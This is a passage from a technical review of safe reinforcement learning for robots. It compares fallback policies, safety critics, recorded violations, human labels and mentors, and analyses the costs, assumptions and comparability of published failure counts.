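For most tasks, Wendl and colleagues obtained a fallback policy by training in simulators with varied physics, such as different motor strengths, and adding a penalty where the simulators gave different results. This made the policy cautious wherever the simulation might be wrong. For one Safety Gym task, they trained a policy on 2 million recorded transitions and penalised it for going beyond the data.

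For the real car, they also trained a fallback on 25,000 transitions from the car itself. To record them safely, they drove the car with the fallback policy from the simulator. Old data can replace a safe policy only if the data was collected safely or on a system that was expendable.

The third source was a hand-built controller that only brakes. In a navigation task with a goal half the usual size, a learner that started from a trained policy and used braking as its fallback stayed within the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER with a trained fallback. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used. A good initial policy therefore protects the robot and also gives the learner a rough way to do the task.

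If the fallback is unsafe, the outcome depends on whether the model predicts this. If the model correctly predicts that the fallback will exceed the limit from the starting state, SOOPER's test may reject every action the learner proposes and hand control to the fallback anyway. The robot then fails as often as it would under the fallback alone and learns little about alternatives.

The other case is more dangerous. If rain halves a car's braking and none of the plausible models includes rain, the learner keeps control for too long and the car hits the wall, as it does under a reachability controller with the wrong braking rate. The fallback might have been safe if it had driven more slowly from the start, but the switch came too late.

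A cautious fallback policy can tolerate some errors of this kind. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's actions, up to an eighth of the full range in either direction. SOOPER still met its cost limits, even though the fallback policies had trained without these disturbances.

### Learning the fallback as well

Wachi and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn to return to the start by itself when human rescue is impractical. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) jointly trains a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting state for another attempt.

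The reset policy's value function estimates how well the policy can return to the start from each state. If the forward policy is about to enter a state with a low reset value, the agent aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over. The agent also considers uncertainty in the estimate when deciding whether to abort. As the reset policy improves, the agent can safely go further from the start, so it naturally progresses from easy situations to hard ones.

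In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, *Leave No Trace* greatly reduced the number of times a person had to reset the robot. It also reduced the number of actions that led to irreversible states, though it eliminated neither. It switches policies by much the same rule as methods with a ready-made fallback, but at the start of training its reset policy cannot yet bring the robot back, and its value function has not learned from any experience. *Recovery RL* addresses this problem by training on recorded violations beforehand, whereas *Leave No Trace* learns both the task policy and the reset policy as it goes.

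A state can also be unsafe even if the robot can return from it. A robot that cracks its casing may still drive back to the start, so the reset policy would not detect the damage. And some tasks require irreversible actions, such as cracking an egg.

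## Failures in practice environments, old data and human labels

A learner can also find out about failures from practice in a simulator, old recordings, or a person who points out a dangerous action before any robot tries it. This knowledge protects the robot only to the extent that it holds in the real task.

### Practice first, then the real task

Srinivasan and colleagues' algorithm, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), needs a failure signal and a practice environment where failures do little harm. This can be, for example, a simulator or a real robot that moves slowly while a person watches.

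In the practice phase, the agent learns an easy version of the task with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. At the same time it trains a safety critic and uses it to mask risky actions:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

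Suppose a walking robot's policy chooses a long stride 60 percent of the time, a medium one 30 percent and a short one 10 percent, and the critic estimates their risks at 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02. With ε = 0.1, the mask removes the long stride, so the agent takes the medium stride 75 percent of the time and the short one 25 percent. During practice the agent also seeks out actions whose estimated risk is just below ε, because these show most clearly whether the critic's boundary between safe and unsafe actions is correct.

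In the second phase, the agent starts the real task with the policy and critic from practice. The mask still applies, and a multiplier penalises the policy for proposing actions that the mask would remove. If no sampled action passes the mask, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

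### Which practice episodes to learn from

Old episodes from a reckless policy make careful actions look too dangerous. Suppose the early policies fell 60 percent of the time after a certain careful step, while the current masked policy falls 2 percent of the time. A critic trained on equal numbers of episodes from both would estimate the step's risk at 31 percent. With ε = 0.1, the mask would forbid a step that is now almost safe, and the agent would stop collecting the data that could correct the estimate.

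SQRL therefore trains its critic on a small store of recent episodes from the masked policy. The code departs from this scheme only when it computes the critic's training targets, where it draws the next action from the policy without the mask. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training and would otherwise reject most of the safe actions. As a result, the trained critic estimates the risk of a policy that the agent doesn't follow.

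### A theorem that assumes the transfer works

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- The practice data cover all the states and actions of the new task.
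- An action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above ε.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

With ε = 0.1, the third assumption excludes any action with a 5 percent chance of an immediate fall. The fourth assumption is too weak, because an action that avoids failure only 1 percent of the time satisfies it, but the mask requires an action with a risk below ε.

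The critic's formula defines risk under the dynamics of the practice environment, but none of the assumptions requires the real task to have the same dynamics. A critic that is exact in the practice environment can therefore be badly wrong in the real task, for example if the practice floor was dry and the real floor is wet.

SQRL's default discount of 0.7 weakens the result further, because an action that makes a fall certain seven steps later scores 0.08 and so passes the mask at ε = 0.1.

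### What carried over in simulation

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the simplest, an agent must reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. The SQRL agent fell into the pits in about 1 percent of cases while learning. The threshold ε also controlled how much risk the agent took. With noisy actions, the agent went round the pits at ε = 0.05 and between them at ε = 0.2.

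The second task used a simulated Minitaur robot, which practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with plain SAC after the same practice. Training at the faster speed lasted 500,000 steps, in episodes of at most 500, so it contained at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5 percent refers to episodes, the robot still fell about 50 times or more. The figure also leaves out falls during practice, which lasted another 500,000 steps.

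In the third task, a robot hand with 24 joints practised rotating a cube a quarter turn and then had to rotate it 50% further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than every other method, but plain SAC became better at the task than SQRL did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to SQRL being too cautious.

On the Minitaur, the critic improved learning as well as safety. SQRL learned faster and more steadily than plain SAC, which repeatedly lost much of its performance when it tried new policies that made the robot fall early. Continuing to train the critic during the faster walking task also raised the reward considerably, because it corrected overly pessimistic estimates.

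### Recorded violations and a second policy

Recovery RL uses recordings instead of the practice phase. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that one policy learns poorly when it has to pursue reward and avoid danger at the same time. They therefore train a task policy only to maximise reward and a recovery policy only to minimise the safety critic's estimate of risk.

1. Before the task begins, the algorithm trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded transitions that include violations.
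2. At every step the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
3. Both policies and the critic continue to learn from new experience.

The method switches between policies much as it would with a fallback policy given in advance, but its recovery policy is learned, and there is no guarantee that this policy can rescue the robot.

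When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL stores the action the task policy proposed with the outcome that followed. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. From the stored transition, the task policy learns that proposing to hit the wall moves the robot backwards, which brings it no closer to the goal. If the transition contained the action "reverse" instead, the task policy would learn something about reversing but nothing about its own proposal, and it might propose the wall again. In the experiment that tested this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task without it.

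Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the violations deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot must lift a red block without toppling the objects next to it, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements when it got close.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
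|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

Fewer recordings might have been enough. On the block task, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 transitions, which would contain about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same, but it performed worse with fewer transitions. Performance also fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy were not trained before the task. It fell much less when they were trained beforehand but stopped learning once the task began, so most of the benefit on this task came from the recordings.

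### How to read "2 to 20 times more efficiently"

Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL trades off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. They measure efficiency by

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}.$$

Adding one to both counts avoids division by zero. A method with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, and one with 99 successes and 49 violations scores 2, so the first is ten times as efficient. But an agent that never moves, and so has no successes or violations, scores 1, the same as one with 500 of each. The ratio also depends on when the experiment stops, because once a method has no further violations, its score rises with every success.

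The ratio doesn't count the recorded violations. If the method with 99 successes and 4 violations had learned from the 363 violations in the block recordings, counting them would cut its score from 20 to 0.27, below that of a rival that started with no recordings and failed 49 times. Leaving them out isn't unfair to most of the rivals, since every method with a safety critic received the same recordings. But it means the ratio measures how well a method uses old failures rather than how many failures it needs in total.

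The results support the split into two policies. In simulated comparisons, each averaged over ten runs, the other methods usually completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but with many more violations. One of these methods combined SQRL's mask with a penalty and used the same pretrained critic. In the block tasks, though, the advantage depended on the type of recovery policy. A recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one that followed the critic's gradient. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

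In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, guided only by camera images. Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than the two methods it was compared with there. The factor of 3 is a rough estimate because each method had only three runs.

### Labels in place of failures

A person can often see that an action is dangerous without watching it go wrong. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down the stairs or over electrical cords. Its owner can look at a situation the robot has been in and label each possible action as safe or unsafe. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, collects these labels between episodes and is designed to need as few as possible.

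SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe. Suppose the owner knows that driving forward at full speed is safe beyond some distance from the stairs, but can't name the distance. The owner labels the action safe at 80 cm and unsafe at 20 cm. Every cut-off between the two fits these labels, so the robot needs further labels only in that range. Bennett and colleagues call this range the *region of disagreement*, because rules that fit all the labels so far disagree there. A label at the midpoint, 50 cm, halves the region, and six labels chosen this way shrink it from 60 cm to under 1 cm.

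The robot can only ask about situations it has already observed, so it first has to reach the region of disagreement without doing anything unsafe. SABRE proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the policies that are safe under every rule that fits the labels so far.
2. Using only these policies, it trains the agent to reach the region of disagreement, with a reward for each uncertain state it visits.
3. It runs the resulting policy and asks for labels on the uncertain actions in the states it saw.
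4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, it updates the list of safe policies and starts again.
5. Once little uncertainty remains, it trains a policy for the actual task, still restricted to safe policies.

In a simpler approach, the robot would pursue the task from the start and, whenever it became uncertain, switch to a safe policy and ask for a label. Bennett and colleagues reject this approach because the robot might hardly ever visit the places where a label would be useful, and because they could not bound the number of labels it would request.

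If its assumptions hold, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action. It returns a nearly optimal safe policy with high probability. The number of episodes it needs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is here the permitted shortfall in reward, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing the permitted shortfall from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many episodes but only about three times as many labels.

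The safety guarantee requires that the true rule is among the candidates and that the designer supplies a policy that always takes safe actions, such as standing still. The result about reward also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably optimises any given reward, and limits on the complexity of the environment and the candidate rules. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on the first two conditions a major limitation.

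The SABRE experiment is a small demonstration with four actions, five-step episodes and 21 underlying states. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached about the same reward as a learner without safety limits. It used labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered, or roughly 70 labels if each step counts as one pair. Its rewards were negative at first because it took a low-reward route where it could learn the safety rule faster.

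### Safe now but not later

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to SABRE's assumption that a safe action is always available. They give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h, 1 metre from a brick wall, which has no safe action left. Their objection to the assumption is fair, because a policy that is safe from every state can exist only if there are no irrecoverable states, or if the labels already forbid every action that leads to one. Labelling "keep driving" as safe because the wall is still a metre away does not prevent the crash.

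The LoBiSaRL algorithm allows an action only if it predicts that safe actions will remain available until the episode ends. It gives each state-action pair a safety score, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A fixed curve converts the score into a probability that the action is safe. With the usual logistic curve, scores of 3 and 6.9 give probabilities of 95 and 99.9 percent. The algorithm estimates the weights from binary safety feedback and uses a pessimistic lower bound on the score.

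It then allows for the worst possible decline in the score. The designer supplies a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that changes the state by a limited amount per step. The features are Lipschitz continuous, so a limited change in state causes a limited change in score. Suppose the score must never drop below 6.9, and the conservative policy can lower it by at most 0.02 per step. The lower bound on the score must then be at least 7.9 with 50 steps left and at least 7.1 with 10 steps left. Actions that differ from the conservative policy need an extra margin, because they can change the state faster.

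A limit on each step has to be strict to protect a whole episode. If every action is safe with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance of 50 safe actions in a row is 8 percent. At 99.9 percent per action it is 95 percent. (The theorem as printed raises the probability of an unsafe action to the power of the number of steps, where this calculation needs the probability of a safe one. This is probably a misprint.)

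Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grid worlds where the agent moved in its intended direction 80 percent of the time.

| Method | Reward, relative to ignoring safety | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the current action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions and reduced the reward by about a tenth. The safety rule in these grids had the form that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the real rule has a different form. Unlike SABRE, LoBiSaRL receives its label after taking the action, so it can learn that an action is unsafe only by taking it, unless its model already predicts the danger from other labels.

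### Asking before acting

An agent can avoid that by asking someone what to do before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is enough to prevent irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent observes an input x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes μ, only the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the difference between the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps and its own:

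$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t),$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps with a question to approach 0 as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, where only the average loss per step has to vanish. An agent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per step looks good on average, but has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

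Plaut and colleagues first prove that having a mentor does not always prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls toward zero is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. They divide the inputs into many sections and choose the right action for each independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In a typical version of the construction, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025, but about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all million steps to about 1 in 77,000.

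The agent needs some regularity to do better. Plaut and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is *local generalisation*: if the mentor's action for one input is applied to a similar input, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The algorithm then combines two rules:

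- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate.
- If the chosen policy proposes an action, the agent looks for a similar input for which the mentor showed the same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks.

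The first rule makes mistakes rare, and the second keeps each remaining mistake small because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation.

Regret and the rate of questions both approach 0, but very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. In n dimensions, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we set the unknown constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs would ask questions at 10 percent of a million steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask at 72 percent of them, and it would need 10⁴² steps to bring the rate down to 10 percent. The theorem shows that the agent can become independent in principle, but not that it would do so within a robot's lifetime.

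*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Roughly, an agent that can't see how dangerous its actions are can stay safe only by behaving much like the mentor, and it then earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

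They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then follows their own path. Some earlier theories instead measure the agent's performance only on the states it reaches. By that standard, an agent that has wrecked itself performs perfectly from then on, because no action could improve its situation.

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. The agent also has to wait for the mentor's answer, which a surgical robot can do before an incision but a robot that is losing its balance can't. SABRE's labeller, by contrast, can answer between episodes.

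### When practice and reality differ

Old data can slow down learning about new dangers. Suppose a certain step made a robot fall in 40 of 1,000 tries in the practice environment, but the real floor is more slippery and the same step makes it fall 20 percent of the time. If the critic averages over all its data and blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10 percent, it starts with an estimate of 4 percent and allows the step. After 100 real tries and 20 falls, the estimate is only 5.5 percent. It reaches 10 percent after 600 real tries, when the robot has fallen 120 times on the real floor.

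Recovery RL keeps its recordings in the same store as new experience, so it is exposed to this problem. With a small store of recent episodes, like the one SQRL uses in practice, the critic would adapt faster, provided it continues to learn during the real task. But the store would also lose old examples of failures sooner.

The transfer tests so far have been mild. Besides changing the speed, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the Minitaur with 25 percent more foot friction. They also varied friction and body mass at random and found that the robot could still learn safely, which suggests a way to prepare for unfamiliar conditions. All of these tests were in simulation. They leave for future work how the critic should handle states unlike any in its practice data.

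Even data from the same robot can leave gaps. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the basic block task, it was in control for at least 95 percent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent it. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never in control because the critic had missed all of the violations, although its recordings came from the same robot and the same kind of obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could alert a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. This might have helped in the block task, but not on the real robot, where the critic would not have sent an alert.

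A hazard that was absent from practice is even harder to detect. A robot that has only practised on flat floors has no data about stairs, so its critic must extrapolate at the top of a staircase, and its estimate could be anything. SABRE can fail in the same way if its candidate rules are too narrow. If they use only the distance to the stairs, they all classify driving forward from 90 cm as safe. The robot will then run over a cord lying there without asking about it.

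An agent with a mentor has better protection, because it asks the mentor whenever the situation looks unfamiliar. This works for a staircase, which looks nothing like a flat floor, but not for black ice, which a camera can hardly distinguish from wet road. The agent matches the ice to a similar earlier input and repeats an action that the mentor approved on a surface with good grip.

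## What each assumption costs in practice

A robot with a map, a fallback policy or a mentor fails less often than one with only a failure signal, but someone has to provide that help. A small example shows how much each kind of help reduces failures.

### Ten doors

Suppose an agent faces ten closed doors. Three are fatal, one hides a reward, and six are empty. The agent opens untried doors in random order until it finds the reward. If a door kills the agent, a replacement continues and knows which doors have already been tried.

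Suppose the agent has only a failure signal and the doors have nothing in common. If it tries the doors in random order, each fatal door is equally likely to come before or after the reward. The agent therefore opens each fatal door with probability 1/2, for an expected 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 failures. By the same argument, it opens three of the six empty doors on average, for a total of 5.5 tries including the reward.

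Now suppose that every fatal door has a scorch mark, and that the agent recognises the mark as a warning after one failure. It then fails at most once. The probability that it finds the reward before opening any of the three fatal doors is 1/4, so the expected number of failures is 0.75.

The scorch mark halves the expected number of failures, but the chance of at least one failure stays at 75 percent because the agent learns what the mark means only by failing. The mark is therefore useful to a designer with many cheap robots, but not to one whose only robot would break at the first failure. But if the reward door also has a scorch mark, an agent that has failed once never opens that door, so in 75 percent of cases it never finds the reward.

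If the agent knows which doors are fatal, it has seven left to try. It is equally likely to find the reward on any try from the first to the seventh, so it needs (1 + 7)/2 = 4 tries on average and never fails. If the list of fatal doors leaves one out, the agent has a 50 percent chance of opening that door before it finds the reward.

An agent that knows only one safe door, an empty one, can open it forever without failing, but it can't justify trying another. Three of the other nine doors are fatal, so trying a new one would fail with probability 1/3, far above any sensible failure limit.

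With a practice copy of the doors, the agent still fails 1.5 times on average, but only in the copy. It then goes straight to the reward behind the real doors. If the copy has the doors in a different order, the practice doesn't help, and the agent fails another 1.5 times on average with the real ones.

Finally, a mentor could tell the agent whether a door is fatal before the agent opens it. The agent would then ask 5.5 questions on average, open four doors and never fail.

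### What the designer pays for

Outside the example, each kind of help is also imperfect.

| Assumption | Who supplies it, and in what form | What it guarantees | What breaks it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a failure signal | A sensor or a person, as a 1 after each failure | Nothing before the first failure, and usually only a measured failure rate later | Failures that nobody detects or can reset | Failures, including the first one |
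| Hazards resemble one another | The designer, as features or a limit on how fast danger can change | Safety of untried actions close enough to tried ones, if the limit is right | Sudden changes, misleading features | Some failures or a safe starting point, and reward lost to wide margins |
| Known unsafe states | An engineer, as a map, test or distance, usually with a model of the dynamics | No failures, if the description and the model are correct | A missing hazard, weaker brakes than the model has | Engineering, and reward lost when the filter blocks safe actions |
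| A safe policy | An engineer or an earlier training run, as a controller and a rule for when it takes over | Failures within the limit, if the controller takes over in time | Conditions outside the range the designer considered | Engineering or data, and reward lost to early takeovers |
| Practice or old data | Whoever builds the simulator or records the failures | Nothing, unless practice matches the real task | Differences between practice and reality | Computing, data collection and failures during practice |
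| Human labels or advice | A person who knows the task, as answers or corrections | About the same safety as the person's own judgement | Dangers the person misses, or no time to ask | Human time |

Most methods rely on more than one of these assumptions. Wendl and colleagues' method needs known limits on the dynamics as well as a safe policy. The latent filters that Mootz and colleagues studied learn from labelled outcomes, but they keep the robot safe only if a backup policy acts safely after they refuse an action.

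### When failures are cheap enough

A failure limit of 0.03 per episode allows 60 expected failures over 2,000 episodes. If each failure costs 10 dollars, the total is 600 dollars, and hardly any engineering to prevent failures would be worth its price. If each costs 50,000 dollars, the total is 3 million dollars.

Suppose an engineer could prevent all 60 failures by writing a description of the unsafe states, and that writing it costs $30,000. The description saves money if a failure costs more than $30,000/60 = $500. If it prevents only half of the failures, the break-even cost is $1,000 per failure.

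The figure of 60 failures is optimistic because it assumes the learner stays within the limit from the first episode. The agents of Bharadhwaj and colleagues needed about 500 episodes to get within their limit. If the learner fails in 10 percent of its first 500 episodes, it has 50 failures in that period and another 45 in the remaining 1,500 episodes. With 95 failures to prevent, the break-even price falls to about 316 dollars.

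With an expensive robot, the designer also can't check the limit by experiment. Suppose each failure costs 50,000 dollars and the designer accepts an expected loss of 5,000 dollars over the 2,000 training episodes. The limit is then 0.1 expected failures in total, or 0.00005 per episode. By the 3/n rule, the designer would need 60,000 episodes without a failure to support that limit, which is 30 times the length of the training run. The designer therefore has to rely largely on prior knowledge to be confident that the robot is safe.

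Real figures for damage are scarce. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of what is at stake rather than actual repair bills. It describes the cameras and laser scanners of full-scale humanoid robots, which weigh 30 to 80 kg, as "critical vulnerabilities worth thousands of dollars", and warns that one uncontrolled fall can also ruin the motors.

The fall-protection system reduces the cost of each failure, not the number of failures. When a predictor detects signs of an unavoidable fall, a second policy takes over to protect the robot's fragile parts. On a Unitree G1, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3 percent compared with unprotected falls and eliminated 99.3 percent of collisions involving vulnerable components. If such protection cut the average damage per fall from $5,000 to $500, 60 falls would cost $30,000 instead of $300,000.

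Fall protection also requires preparation. Meng and colleagues simulated 81,920 falls and weighted contact forces by each body part's vulnerability, using 1,000 for the head and hands and 0.5 for the torso. The falls came from a controller that could already walk. An untrained policy may fall differently, so the protection could be weaker early in training, when most falls happen.

### What learning from a failure signal still requires

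A method that receives only a failure signal still needs someone or something to detect failures and reset the robot, and it needs hazards that resemble one another. Many experiments also supply a simulator or a controller that can already do part of the task.

Detecting failure can be difficult even when the signal is only a 0 or 1. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a hobby-grade robot arm that practises putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again, so each task resets the other. A program uses camera images to detect whether an attempt has succeeded. It needed three corrections before it was reliable, because perspective made a cube in the tray appear to lie outside it, a cube in mid-air could appear to be inside, and the arm hid the tray at the moment of release.

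A program that detects failures from a camera could make the same kinds of mistakes, and missed failures make a policy look safer than it is. If the program misses one failure in five, a policy that fails in 3.75 percent of episodes appears to meet a 3 percent limit.

Learning also has to continue after a failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' algorithm starts a new episode after each one, which it can do freely in their simulator.

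In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when resets become rare. They used simulation to train two vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot had to put objects on plates and other receptacles, and each task lasted 80 steps. Between resets, each task began with the objects wherever the previous task had left them.

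| Scene reset | OpenVLA, tasks completed | SpatialVLA, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Objects gradually drifted out of the robot's reach, and every later attempt then failed whatever the robot did. A short script solved much of the problem by checking between tasks whether an object had left the table or the robot's workspace, and resetting the scene if so. This check, combined with returning the arm to its usual position after each task, raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14 to 64 percent, even though scheduled resets still came only every 32 tasks. The check still performed best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets.

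The script tests for irrecoverable states, and a learner with only a failure signal has no such test. Wu and colleagues also let the robot learn to reset the scene itself, as in *Leave No Trace*, but this worked no better than the scheduled resets alone. Resetting was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and the robot could still push objects out of reach while it practised.

The real arm also needed intervention, although its two tasks reset each other. The policy that fills the tray worked on its first attempt when run alone, but in continuous practice it failed all five times because each attempt started with the arm wherever the previous one had ended. Returning the arm to a fixed position between attempts solved this, and the same step improved SpatialVLA's results in simulation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

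Telrandhe and Sharma recorded how long practice took a robot arm over five sessions with 79 attempts. The arm ran for 51 minutes and succeeded 58 times. It spent about a quarter of that time returning to its starting position and checking results. Their averages imply that a person spent about five minutes setting up and helping, including 130 seconds on one repair. At those rates, 10,000 attempts would take over 100 hours of robot time and almost 11 hours of human time. The policies did not learn during the sessions, so these figures don't show how much practice a learner needs.

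Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a neural network as their safety critic. It extends what it has learned to similar states, which helps only if similar states are about equally dangerous. This requirement is easy to overlook, as they write that they make no assumptions about the structure of the problem. In the ten-door example, meeting it lowers the expected number of failures from 1.5 to 0.75.

A starting controller can be just as easy to miss. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the simulated quadruped began with a controller that let it stand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with a learner that receives only a penalty when a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, leaves the safe region. That learner started from a policy that could already follow a flight path. The paper gives a good reason, to avoid poor early exploration and keep the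 comparison fair, but the learner's results don't show what a penalty alone can achieve.

Training without a simulator requires other equipment. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a teacher robot to protect a humanoid while it learns, detect its failures and reset it automatically. This reduces the human work per attempt, but the designer needs a second robot strong enough to handle the humanoid, which rules out larger humanoids for now. Someone also has to design and tune the training programme by hand for each task.

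### Engineering and attention

Provably safe methods need a safety model that covers every relevant aspect of safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as inapplicable where no such model exists, and states that control barrier functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

The same paper reports a search of two databases that found 620 papers, of which it counted 47 as provably safe reinforcement learning. The general-purpose methods among them had by then mostly been run on small test problems such as grid worlds, pendulums and quadrotors.

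Research papers seldom report how many hours someone spent describing the hazards, though they routinely report how many steps an agent trained for. Each designer therefore has to estimate the figure given as 30,000 dollars in the break-even calculation.

Human supervision is easier to measure, though the usual figure, the share of steps a person controls, can mislead. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator watches a real robot learn and takes over when a failure is close but still avoidable. The operator controls roughly 15 to 20 percent of the robot's steps early in training and at most 3 percent near the end. That is 9 to 12 minutes per hour of practice at first and less than 2 minutes later.

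The operator has to watch the robot the whole time, because nobody knows in advance when it will need a correction. The operator also has to recognise danger and act as the fallback policy, jobs that other methods give to separate components. Lower intervention rates save human time only once the robot can practise unsupervised or one person can watch several robots.

### Why published failure counts are hard to compare

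A failure that an operator prevents doesn't appear in the failure count. Suppose one robot fails 100 times during training, while another fails 5 times and an operator rescues it 95 times. The second robot looks 20 times safer, although each would have failed 100 times without an operator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations also record fallback behaviour, human resets and interventions that stop an action from reaching the robot.

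Counts also depend on whether the cost accrues at every step or only once. Suppose a robot should stay out of a hazardous area. Policy A enters it in 10 percent of episodes and stays for 200 steps, while policy B enters it in 30 percent and leaves after 10 steps. With a cost of 1 per step in the area, A averages 20 per episode and B averages 3, so B looks safer. But if entering the area destroys the robot, A is safer because it enters less often.

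Papers also set different cost limits. On Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0 for all the methods they compared with their own. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark that takes some of its tasks from Safety Gymnasium, counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. A policy that averages 20 would therefore count as safe in *CRAX* but exceed the limit Wagner and colleagues used. A limit of 25 is also meaningless when a failure ends the episode, because the cost per episode can never exceed 1.

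Methods trained for the same number of steps can have different numbers of episodes in which to fail. In 500,000 steps, a policy that always falls after 50 steps falls 10,000 times, while one that always falls after 500 steps falls 1,000 times, though both fail in every episode. Part of the apparent gain in safety then comes from having fewer episodes.

Many failure counts leave out failures from before the main training run, such as the recorded violations that Recovery RL learns from. Definitions of a violation also vary. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers often weaken the requirement to *legal safety*, under which a collision doesn't count if another road user made it unavoidable. This definition is reasonable for assigning blame, but it leaves out collisions that still damage the car.

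A low violation count can also mean that the agent has learned very little. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) compared several methods, including Recovery RL, on simulated walking and running robots. CPQ had the fewest violations but failed to reach an acceptable reward.

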